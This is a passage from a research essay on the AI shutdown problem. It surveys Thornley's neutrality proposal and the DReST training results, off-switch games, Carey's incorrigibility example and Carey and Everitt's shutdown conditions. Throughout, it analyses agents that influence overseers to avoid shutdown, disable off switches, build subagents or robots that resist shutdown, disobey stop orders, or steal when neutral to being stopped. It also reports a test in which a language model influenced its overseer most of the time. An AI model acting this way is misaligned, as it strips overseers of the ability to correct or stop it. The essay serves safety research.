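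To cover such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition called Neutrality+. The agent chooses option X over option Y whenever

Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y),

where u_l(X) is the expected utility of X if the run has length l, and the sum covers every length that could occur. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length, given the option it chose. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out.

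Here the quick dollar scores 1 for a short run and 1 for a long one, a total of 2. The investment scores 0 and 3, a total of 3, so the agent invests.

Before it can add these scores, the agent needs a common scale for runs of different lengths. Designers can create one by training it to treat certain gambles as equally good. For example, it might be indifferent between an extra dollar in a short run and an extra dollar in a long run, when each length has a 50 per cent chance. Thornley's proof then works by moving value from one length to another:

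1. Start with a slightly worse version of the investment, with scores of 0 and 2.5. By Neutrality, the agent prefers the real investment, which scores 0 and 3.
2. Move 1.2 from the long run to the short one, giving 1.2 and 1.3. On the common scale, the agent finds this just as good as 0 and 2.5.
3. The new option beats the quick dollar at both lengths, since 1.2 and 1.3 are both more than 1. By Neutrality, the agent prefers it.
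4. The agent therefore prefers the investment to the quick dollar.

The last step assumes that the agent's preferences carry over from one comparison to the next. The second also relies on a weak form of the standard rule that replacing part of a gamble with something equally good makes no difference.

Designers don't have to weight the two run lengths equally. They could make a dollar in a short run count for half as much as a dollar in a long one, and the agent would act as though short runs were half as likely as long ones. Whatever the weights, the agent acts as though it can't change the odds of stopping at each moment, but it doesn't have to believe this. Thornley's agent can know that it could prevent a shutdown and still have no reason to give anything up to get one length over another.

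### Training agents to vary how long they run

Developers usually train agents to find the best action and take it every time, so training an agent to choose randomly requires a different kind of reward. Thornley and his colleagues devised one called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent faces the same situation repeatedly and gets less reward for choosing a run length that it has already chosen often.

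For a coin of value c in the i-th run of a series, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of this length. λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible run lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run four times in a row. In the fifth run, the best coin earns 0.9² = 0.81 if the agent chooses the long run again, and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 if it chooses the short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between the two lengths. It does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as it can in whichever it chooses.

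An earlier study tried DReST on simple agents, each learning a single gridworld, a small map of squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether agents would behave the same way on maps they had never seen. The maps contain walls, coins and a button that delays shutdown by a number of steps. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train agents on 976 maps, then tested them on 200 new maps. For comparison, they also trained default agents, whose reward was the value of each coin they collected.

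They measured two things:

- **Neutrality** is how evenly the agent spreads its choices between lengths: −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, an 80–20 split scores about 0.72, and always choosing the same length scores 0.
- **Usefulness** is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice questions. Each question described a low-value coin that the agent could reach in time and a high-value coin that it could reach only by pressing the delay button. The 1,000 test questions used larger coin values.

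| Agent | Neutrality, default | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, default | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Gridworld, A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Language model | 0.000 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The default language model always pressed the button and took the larger coin. Where Cullen and colleagues report counts for each choice, the DReST model did this 436 times and took the smaller coin without pressing the button 564 times. It never picked the three worse options.

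The DReST agents' higher Usefulness on new maps was surprising because the default PPO agent had scored higher on the training maps, 0.947 against 0.886. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random stopped the DReST agents from learning the training maps too closely.

These are good results for training random choice between lengths, though the language model had to cope only with new numbers and reordered answers. They don't yet show that such agents would allow shutdown. Cullen and colleagues ran one small test of that, with 100 questions in which the language model could influence the person deciding when to shut it down. In their example, it could

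- leave the overseer alone, with a 90 per cent chance of an early shutdown and 21 coins, and a 10 per cent chance of a late shutdown and 46 coins; or
- influence the overseer, with a 25 per cent chance of an early shutdown and 8 coins, and a 75 per cent chance of a late shutdown and 30 coins.

Influencing the overseer yields slightly more coins on average (24.5 against 23.5) but fewer coins at each run length. The default model chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model did so 47 per cent of the time.

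That is a large drop, but a neutral agent would never have chosen to influence the overseer in this example. A rate of 47 per cent is also close to chance. The model may have learned to choose at random whenever a question mentions early and late shutdowns, which Thornley's argument is supposed to rule out. Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of Neutrality+ to future work and accept that POST might be as hard to train reliably as good goals. Thornley hypothesises that it will be easier, partly because trainers can easily see how long a run lasted and so can reward the right behaviour accurately.

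### What the agent gives up

Thorstad objects that these agents gain safety by performing worse. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin, a long run yields 100, and the agent can get the long run by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and gets 100 coins, while an agent that picks each length half the time gets an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5.

Both agents get a perfect Usefulness score, because the measure compares each with the best it could have done for the run length it chose. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, since the long run could be worth any amount. With more lengths to choose from, the agent could also lose a larger share of the available value. If there were ten lengths and only the longest were worth much, the agent would get about a tenth of what an ordinary agent gets.

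He compares the agent to someone who argues against paying taxes because you'll wish you had kept the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues accept that Usefulness, as they define it, differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. To collect the most coins overall, an agent would have to choose the longer run every time, and they are trying to avoid that preference. Thornley replies more fully that a capable agent in the real world wouldn't choose at random between run lengths, because every option leaves every length possible. It would instead follow Neutrality+ and would still invest and plan, much as you would if you were certain that you couldn't change your chance of dying at any moment.

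This is a good answer to the complaint about random choice, but an agent that ignores how its actions affect its chance of being stopped can still lose far more than half of what it might have earned.

### Harm to others in the course of its work

Thornley gives an example in which that drawback harms third parties. An agent with the goal of increasing its user's bank balance can work or steal. Working earns $1 at the first step, with a 1 per cent chance that people then shut the agent down. Stealing earns $2, with a 99 per cent chance of shutdown. If people leave the agent running, it makes another $100 whether it worked or stole.

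An ordinary agent works because it expects about $100 from working and about $3 from stealing. A neutral agent steals because stealing leaves it with $2 instead of $1 if people shut it down early, and $102 instead of $101 if they don't.

People often rely on the threat of being stopped to discourage bad behaviour. That threat has no effect on a neutral agent, which cares about being stopped only if it changes how well a run of a given length goes. Unless its goal also includes avoiding harm to others, such an agent may hurt people for a very small gain.

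Thornley replies that every design short of full alignment will sometimes do things people dislike, and that this agent at least lets people shut it down. They can then retrain it to care about whether it breaks the law. If theft scores 0 instead of 2, working is better at both lengths, so the agent works. He argues that developers need to get only POST right on the first attempt and can then correct the agent's other goals as often as they like.

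Retraining would prevent later thefts, but the first victim would still have lost the money. Relying on retraining might be acceptable if developers can find such faults in a test environment or pay compensation afterwards. It is a poor defence against a first mistake that kills people, and a more capable agent could do much more damage before anyone stopped it.

Neutral agents have one clear advantage over indifferent agents in protecting bystanders. In the earlier example of machinery on a building site, an indifferent agent wouldn't give up 0.01 to make the machines halt safely, because its correction cancelled the damage from an unsafe stop. Under Neutrality+, nothing cancels that damage. If people stop the agent, it scores 2 with safe software and −1,000 without it, so with equal weights it will give up 0.01 for the safe software. It will prepare for a safe stop at any moment when people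 might stop it, provided its goal counts the harm from an unsafe stop.

How much the agent prepares for shutdown depends on the weight its designers gave to each possible run length. In Thornley's formula, these weights don't change when the agent learns that people are about to shut it down. So if its weights treat a shutdown within the next hour as rare, the agent might begin a job that would be dangerous to abandon, even after hearing that such a shutdown is almost certain.

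Another difficulty is deciding what counts as shutdown. Thornley suggests defining it as receiving a specific signal, so that being hit by a car doesn't count. Otherwise, a robot that doesn't care how long it runs might walk into traffic. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot will receive the signal at the fifth step whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an equal chance of a utility of 4 or 0, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it gets 3, so it waits.

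The same definition gives the robot a reason to stop anyone from disabling it without the shutdown signal. A bystander who sees it about to hurt someone but can't send the signal may pull out its power cable. The robot treats this like being hit by a car, and will use resources to prevent it. Designers could reduce this danger by counting a loss of power as a shutdown signal, or by putting emergency stop buttons where the public can reach them.

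### Preventing or causing shutdown as a side effect

A neutral agent may still block a shutdown without meaning to. Thornley imagines the paperclip agent building a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent gives up nothing by covering the button, so Neutrality doesn't rule this out. He suggests giving people several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block every one by accident.

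The agent may also treat surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power. Suppose that in the paperclip example, an agent that resists and gets a second step concludes that it must be very capable, so it expects to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so under Neutrality+ the agent resists.

But surviving after a feeble attempt to avoid shutdown would be even stronger evidence of power. If the agent expects 11 paperclips in that case, it makes the feeblest attempt it can. In Thornley's numbers, this raises its chance of avoiding shutdown from 10 per cent to only 10.01 per cent. He also expects that surviving after allowing shutdown would usually be better news, because it would suggest people are willing to let the agent pursue its goal.

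A more serious problem, which indifferent agents share, is managing the news. Suppose the agent is about to learn whether it will have a chance to earn an extra $3. It knows that if it gets the chance, people will probably shut it down before it can use it. The agent can build a robot now that will resist the shutdown on its behalf, but only if the news is good. Building the robot lowers the chance of an early shutdown from 40 per cent to 10 per cent.

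The robot raises the share of long runs in which the agent earns the $3, so its expected earnings in a long run rise from $2.50 to about $3.33. A short run is worth $2 either way. The agent therefore builds the robot if it is free, even though it doesn't value the extra time itself. If it weights short and long runs equally, it will pay up to about 42 cents for the robot.

Thornley thinks this is unlikely to matter much in practice. The agent has to commit before the news arrives, because afterwards it will have no reason to spend resources on resisting. Committing takes resources, and people can try to increase the amount required. That should deter the agent when the possible gain is small, but an agent that expects to earn millions from good news could afford an expensive commitment.

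The agent can also respond to bad news by arranging its own shutdown, like the indifferent agent that built an arm to press its button whenever a coin landed tails. If it stops early after every loss, its long runs contain only wins. Thornley notes that, in a more extreme version, an agent that can rewrite its own preferences makes itself shut down at once after all but the very best news. He calls this "quite benign", which may be true for an agent working alone. But if people depend on the agent to run a hospital's supplies or an emergency service, it would stop when things were going badly and they needed it most.

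An agent might also get around the shutdown button by building subagents. Neutrality concerns only how long the agent itself runs, and an agent that wants paperclips may also value those made after it has stopped. Building a helper that keeps making them would then lead to a better outcome however long the agent ran, and a helper that resisted shutdown might make even more. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an AI to get helpers is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. To make a capable helper that isn't neutral, it would probably need a new training process, which people could watch for and which might produce a helper whose goals differ from its own.

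That is reassuring as long as copying is the option that takes the fewest resources, but less so if capable AI systems without this training are already available for the agent to hire. Even neutral copies won't stop just because the original has, so people need a way to shut down every copy.

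## Agents that defer to a human's decision to stop them

Thornley's neutral agents allow shutdown because they have nothing to gain by spending resources to prevent it. An agent might also allow shutdown because it expects the person who can shut it down to know something it doesn't.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors turned this idea into a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount U to a human. The human knows U but can't simply tell the robot what it is. The robot has beliefs about U and wants to do what is best for the human. It has three options:

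- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
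- Waiting for a human who never makes a mistake is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot waits for the human to decide, because the human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the off switch or press it itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to wait by how much better waiting is than its next best option. If the human is faultless, this is the smaller of the good the robot would miss by switching itself off (0.6 × 10 = 6) and the harm it would risk by acting (0.4 × 20 = 8). Neither amount can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks the action could be good or bad. It gains even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the action is good, though only by 0.001 × 20 = 0.02.

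The result depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If lightning triggered it at random, the robot would learn nothing from being stopped and would have an ordinary incentive to protect itself.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that whether a robot should defer to a human depends on how sure the robot is and how well the human decides. For example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't have an off switch that the toddler can use.

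Suppose the robot is more confident, and gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9 and the bad one 0.1. Acting is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e.

The robot waits as long as this value is more than 7, which requires the human's error rate, e, to be below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Above that rate, the robot does better by bypassing the human.

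Stopping a good action and allowing a bad one have different effects on whether the robot should defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula that allows a different error rate for each. If n is the chance that the human stops a good action and m the chance that they allow a bad one, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − n) − 2m in this example. The robot stops deferring to a human who never allows a bad action but stops more than 22 per cent of good ones. It has no reason to stop deferring to a human who never stops a good action, because even if that human allows every bad one, the result is the same as if the robot had acted without waiting.

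This is a problem for safety because a confident robot has the most reason to bypass a careful operator, who would rather stop several harmless actions than allow a disastrous one.

With the original odds of 0.6 and 0.4, a doubtful robot values waiting at 6 − 14e, which falls below zero once the human errs more than about 43 per cent of the time. The robot then switches itself off, because it doesn't trust the human to stop it when they should. A robot that is certain the action is good will bypass any human who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is fallible, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

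People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* models this with a human who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A higher β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, the human wrongly stops the +10 action about 12 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action only 2 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 7.9, so the confident robot defers. With β at 10, the error rates rise to 27 and 12 per cent and waiting is worth about 6.3, so the robot acts on its own.

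Designers could try to keep the robot deferential by making it less sure of what people want than the evidence warrants, but too much uncertainty would also make it bad at choosing which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this drawback grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so the approach may work worst in the most complicated jobs.

### Obedience that fades as the robot learns

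In the off-switch game the robot makes one decision, but a working robot would receive many orders and learn from them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders and decides each time whether to obey. The paper proves that the best such robot always obeys only if the human always gives the best order. If the human sometimes errs, a robot that acts on what it has inferred can do better than one that always obeys.

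The robot does better by disobeying. In simulations, it obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders it already agreed with. An owner might want this from a self-driving car when a child accidentally turns on manual control, but it is less welcome when the owner is trying to switch off a robot because it has learned the wrong thing.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* asks for something stronger. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines deference as leaving certain decisions to humans, possibly even when the AI believes that it understands better what is right. The robot in the off-switch game has no reason to do this. It defers because it thinks the human knows better, and when it stops thinking so, it stops deferring. (The same work warns that too much deference could also lead to catastrophic errors.)

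Milli and colleagues' robot models a person's preferences as weights on a list of features, and it can go badly wrong if the list leaves something out. Suppose a delivery robot assumes that people only want deliveries to be faster and cheaper. Its operator orders it to take a slower, more expensive route because the usual one passes a school at closing time. The order makes no sense under the robot's assumption, so the robot treats it as a mistake and ignores it.

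In the simulations, robots that were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did well in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to err on the side of obedience for now.

They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys its first few orders unconditionally and checks how well its method of inference would have predicted them. If the predictions are poor, the robot probably has the wrong list of features, so it keeps obeying. A trial of ten orders helped the robots that were missing features and did not harm the others.

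### A robot with a mistake in its goal

The trial period doesn't catch every mistake. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey imagines a robot that can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. During the trial, the human always chooses the good action, and the robot's predictions look perfect because it perceives only one action. Once the trial ends, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never obey an order to shut down.

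Carey's main example is a programming error. The true value of a risky action is 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a plus sign instead of the minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and treats the human's orders as evidence about it, as it should under the theory. But whatever the value of θ, the robot expects the risky action to be better than both the safe action and shutdown, which is worth 0, so no order can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. People lose 50 in those cases, which lowers their average payoff by 2.5. Since they can gain at most 2 in any other case, they would be better off never turning the robot on.

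One repair is to program the robot to obey any shutdown order without evaluating it. The human can then order the safe action first. A correct robot complies and earns 1, while a faulty one heads for the risky action and is shut down, so the average payoff is 0.9. But if the faulty robot finds a route around the place where the order takes effect, it goes that way and the expected loss returns.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem is correct, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs about human preferences are basically sound. People want an off switch mainly in case those beliefs are unsound. Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module whose code programmers could verify and that would work even if they had made large mistakes elsewhere. The robot would also need some reason to keep the module and none to remove it. He thinks this is feasible, but the robot's uncertainty would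 then no longer be the main safeguard.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a robot's ignoring its off switch is a feature, citing Milli and colleagues, or a bug, citing Carey. A robot that acts on its own judgment is useful if people mostly press the switch by accident or in confusion, but dangerous if they press it because that judgment has gone wrong.

### Other ways for the robot to learn

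In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by letting them decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then choose for itself. *The Veto Variable* concludes that whether the robot defers depends on what other information is available and on how well the robot judges its own uncertainty.

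Suppose the confident robot faces a human who errs 10 per cent of the time. Waiting is worth 9 − 1.1 = 7.9. If the robot could instead disable the switch, read the human's old messages, and judge the action with an error rate of 5 per cent, that would be worth 9 − 0.55 = 8.45. The robot would therefore disable the switch, even though it was uncertain and well-meaning and the human was fairly reliable.

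The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational human. In its example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code it has is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

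| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the human must decide based only on the software version. The human stops the code on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where running it is worth 2. The overall average is 1.

The human and the AI do better if the AI runs old code without asking and waits for the human's decision only when it has new code. The human then knows that any request concerns new code, and allows it only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So in the best plan for both of them, the AI bypasses the human half the time.

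If the AI could tell the human which code it had, the human could decide every case correctly, for an average of 2, and the AI could always wait. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the human somewhat more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, sometimes makes the AI defer less. This matters because a very capable AI would probably know much that its operators didn't, and couldn't easily explain all of it.

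The model also assumes that asking the human takes no time or attention. In the confident robot's case, waiting for a faultless human is worth 9 and acting without asking is worth 7, so the robot wouldn't ask if doing so took time and attention worth more than 2.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions whether uncertainty about human preferences would lead an AI to defer to humans. The AI might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn what people actually prefer.

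The first problem arises, for example, when an agent judges each option by its worst possible outcome. If the doubtful robot from the first example did this, with a human who errs 1 per cent of the time, it would switch itself off. Waiting is worth 5.86 on average, but there is a small chance that the human will approve the −20 action by mistake, so the robot gives up valuable information to be sure of 0. The second problem includes the fallible humans above but is broader, because even a person who is thinking clearly may press a switch for reasons that have little to do with whether the action is good for them.

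### A request to stop as evidence of danger

Thornley's first theorem implies that an agent which prefers running to being shut down will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad replies that this describes what the agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but would rather drop it once he has told the dog to.

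He argues that a request to stop can change an agent's preferences in two ways. First, it is evidence that something may be about to go badly wrong, especially if people can express how worried they are. Second, an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will see a difference between carrying on unasked and carrying on after being told to stop. The second change violates Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. The first doesn't, but it can still reverse what the agent does.

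To illustrate the first with invented numbers, suppose an agent believes that carrying on is worth 10, apart from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. Carrying on is then worth about 9, and shutdown is worth 0. Suppose also that people would ask it to stop in 90 per cent of the cases that were heading for catastrophe and in 1 per cent of the others. After a request, the chance of catastrophe is

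(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.3 per cent.

Carrying on is now worth about −73, so the agent wants to shut down.

The agent doesn't have to share human values closely for this to work. It would still stop if it rated the catastrophe at −112 instead of −1,000. This supports Thorstad's point that an agent can be far from perfectly aligned and still heed an emphatic warning.

A request to stop is strong evidence of danger only if people rarely make one in harmless cases. If they also asked the agent to stop in half of those cases, for maintenance or to save electricity, a request would raise the agent's estimate of the chance of catastrophe only to about 0.18 per cent. Carrying on would still be worth about 8, so the evidence alone wouldn't persuade the agent to stop. The agent would also need the respect for people's wishes that Thorstad describes.

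Suppose the agent wants paperclips and doesn't care about people at all. It can make 10 paperclips whether or not humanity suffers a catastrophe. From the request, the agent learns that people are worried and may be about to press the button. Their worry doesn't affect the number of paperclips, but pressing the button would, so the request gives the agent more reason to resist. In Thorstad's model, the request comes before the agent has a chance to interfere with the button, but an agent that expected such requests might disable the button before receiving one.

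An agent also learns little from a request to stop if it already knows how its plan will affect people. The argument works best for an agent that means well but has overlooked something.

Thorstad accepts that his opponents could escape the argument by assuming that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. He says they would have to defend this assumption, which goes far beyond the claim that agents won't always do what people want. He is right that Thornley's theorem doesn't establish it. But Thorstad is asking whether existing arguments show that catastrophic agents would be hard to stop, while someone designing an off switch has to plan for an agent whose values have failed. The values of Carey's faulty robot failed because of a single sign error, without any hostility to people.

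### Whose preferences count

In the off-switch game, a faultless human is one who never makes a mistake about their *own* preferences. Other people matter only as much as that human cares about them.

Suppose an action is worth 10 to a factory's owner and −30 to the people living next door. If the owner gives the neighbours' losses less than a third of the weight of their own gains, they approve it. The robot has deferred perfectly and the owner has made no error in the sense the theorem requires, but the neighbours are worse off. The definitions of safe shutdown in *Human Control* also measure benefit by a single human's utility.

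The absence of a stop request can also mislead the agent. In the catastrophe example, people would request a stop 90 per cent of the time if there were real danger, so when no request comes, the agent lowers its estimate of the danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. That is reasonable if the people watching would speak up, but if they are making money from the agent and would rather not look too closely, the agent lowers its estimate without good reason.

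Conitzer similarly argues that any design that relies on people to order the stop requires them to be able to judge when the AI should stop, and then to act on that judgement. He worries that they may be tempted to keep the AI running because it benefits them.

If a neighbour pressed the switch instead, the robot would treat this as evidence about the *owner's* preferences. Suppose the robot is reversing a lorry and the neighbour stops it because a child is behind the lorry. If the owner cares about children, the robot learns something important and should stay stopped. If the owner doesn't care about the harm, the neighbour's press is no more informative than a toddler's.

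Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave games with a second human to future work, but they say that the human in their game could, in the extreme case, represent the whole human race. A robot designed this way would value the factory's action at 10 − 30 = −20 and switch itself off without consulting the owner. That protects the neighbours, but the same robot could also refuse an owner's order to stop. If it was confident that carrying on was worth −1 to the owner and +10 to everyone else, it would carry on. The more weight it gives third parties, the less it can learn from any one operator about whether to stop, and if it has misjudged what everyone else wants, the operator may be unable to correct it.

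A shutdown-seeking AI in Conitzer's two sandboxes stops without being ordered to once it is capable enough to reach the button, even if its owner would happily have kept it running. But an agent can do a great deal of harm without unusual abilities. A scheduling program that quietly skips safety inspections at a chemical plant may never be able to break out of a sandbox. People living near the plant need someone other than the owner to be able to order the program to stop, and they need the program to obey regardless of what the order reveals about the owner's wishes.

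## Stopping without harming bystanders

Designers have to specify what an agent should do as it stops, whether it wants shutdown, tolerates it or defers to someone else's decision. Most proposals so far assume that someone can write a goal that means "stop, and do no harm in stopping".

### Switching off and doing nothing else

A shutdown utility function has to pick out harmless behaviour and rank it above everything else. Arbital explains why giving every outcome the same utility fails. A maximiser takes the action with the highest score, so if all actions tie, nothing determines which one it takes. Its internal processes might keep running and produce behaviour that is coherent and harmful. If the agent is operating a crane that is holding a load, dropping the load scores as well as lowering it.

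Arbital requires the goal to produce "just switch yourself off" behaviour in a generally intelligent agent, one that would make paperclips if given a goal about paperclips. This condition excludes trivial answers such as a rock, which would otherwise qualify because it does nothing. A reader of the page suggested bypassing the agent's goals with a routine that cuts the power. That routine specifies how the agent stops, but cutting the power could still cause harm, depending on what the agent was doing.

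Whether an agent can stop without harming bystanders also depends on what it has already set in motion. Arbital's *Low impact* gives the example of an AI that paints a car pink by building self-replicating nanomachines. If operators switch the AI off halfway through, it takes no further action, but the machines keep painting and copying themselves. Yudkowsky's remedy is an abortable plan, which people can stop at any moment with very little further effect. The AI would build a quiet self-destruct into every nanomachine, including the copies, so that the unfinished job and the abort together changed very little.

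The AI has to arrange a way to stop its machines before it starts. Suppose it releases one self-replicating machine and the number doubles every hour. After 20 hours there are about a million. A self-destruct signal that reaches 99.9 per cent of them leaves about a thousand, which grow back to a million in ten hours. If the AI doesn't plan how to recall the machines until it is ordered to stop, it may be unable to. A requirement to keep its plans abortable therefore gives the AI a good reason to use ordinary paint instead of self-replicating machines.

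Arbital recommends working on the shutdown goal first, because a goal that safely aborts everything under way would be harder to write. That order makes sense for research, but protecting bystanders requires the harder goal. Some jobs also can't be stopped partway without causing harm. A surgical robot can't undo an incision, so its safest way to abort may be to keep working until it has closed the wound.

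### Conditions for a beneficial stop

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt try to say exactly what an agent must do for a shutdown button to protect its user. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. It can influence whether the person asks it to stop, and it can ignore the request by opening a new chat window. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

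- **Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, the agent and all its subagents are certain to stop.
- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, stopping would be better than continuing.
- **Caution.** If the agent always stopped, the human's expected utility would be no lower than a neutral level, which Carey and Everitt set at zero. In symbols, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, where U is the human's utility and S = 0 means that the agent has shut down.

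Without the caution requirement, an agent could obey every order and keep its user well informed, yet make itself so indispensable that stopping it would be a disaster. A vigilant user would then have no reason to ask it to stop.

The proof that such an agent is beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least zero, takes four steps.

1. Sort the possible situations by what the human knows when deciding whether to request shutdown.
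2. Where stopping would be better than continuing, the vigilant human requests it and the obedient agent stops. The human gets the value of stopping.
3. Everywhere else, the human expects to do at least as well under the agent's actual policy as by stopping it.
4. Averaged over all situations, the human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always stopped. By caution, that is worth at least zero.

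For example, suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, continuing is worth −20 and stopping is worth 1. In the second, continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth −1. Always stopping averages 0, so the agent is cautious. If a human stops it only in the first situation, the average is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5.

Caution is judged by the average value of stopping, so it permits some terrible stops. Suppose stopping is worth 1 in 99 situations out of 100 and −50 in the last. The average is 0.49, so the agent counts as cautious. A vigilant human may also request shutdown more often than necessary, and might do so in the one situation where it is disastrous. Designers could require every possible stop to be harmless, but then the agent couldn't take any job where stopping at some point would do harm.

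Carey and Everitt also compare ways of building such an agent. One, causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, would solve the earlier problem of the indifferent agent that wouldn't write software to make heavy machines halt safely, even though doing so would lower its score by only 0.01. A causally indifferent agent adds up how well it would do at its normal goal if something beyond its control kept the button unpressed, and how well it would do at its shutdown goal if something beyond its control pressed it. With the safe software, it scores 9.99 + 2 = 11.99. Without it, it scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, so it writes the software. It gains nothing by influencing the button, because it counts both cases whatever it does. But it has no particular reason to tell people what they need to know to be vigilant.

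Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises task reward while treating the three conditions as constraints. To check vigilance and caution exactly, the agent needs the human's true utility function, but designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt accept this and offer the conditions as a target for rougher methods. For caution, they suggest methods that favour small or reversible effects.

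### Including third parties

These definitions include only one human's utility, so a delivery van that stops and blocks a fire station's exit counts as cautious if stopping there suits its owner.

The simplest fix is to add other people's utility to the owner's, but an agent could then pass the caution condition even if stopping leaves bystanders worse off. For example, if stopping is worth 5 to the owner and −3 to pedestrians, the total is 2 and the agent passes. Applying the condition separately to each affected group would protect bystanders, but almost any stop slightly inconveniences somebody, so hardly any agent would pass. A workable rule might count only injuries and other serious losses to third parties.

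The definition of vigilance needs a similar change. It requires only that the human choose well given what they know, so an owner who can't see the pedestrians can be vigilant while the van endangers them. Someone who can see the pedestrians must be able to request the stop. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that users may make harmful requests, and suggest that democratic control of the system might be better than control by its user, though a democratic process could also make inappropriate requests.

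### A car told to stop on a motorway

In Carey and Everitt's model, shutdown is a single event, but a real stop takes time. They mention that directly switching off a system that controls an electricity network could be dangerous. A car poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 90 kilometres an hour in heavy traffic when its operator orders it to stop.

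| What the car does | Time until it has stopped | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off its own steering and brakes | Unpredictable | 30% |
| Brakes hard in its lane | 5 seconds | 5% |
| Pulls over onto the hard shoulder | 15 seconds | 0.2% |
| Drives to the next service area | 20 minutes | 0.1% |

Shutting off all of a self-driving car's systems at once is the most literal way for it to take no further action, and by far the most dangerous. Pulling over is much safer, but the car has to prepare for it by staying near the shoulder, keeping space between itself and other traffic, and having brakes and steering that still work if the main computer fails.

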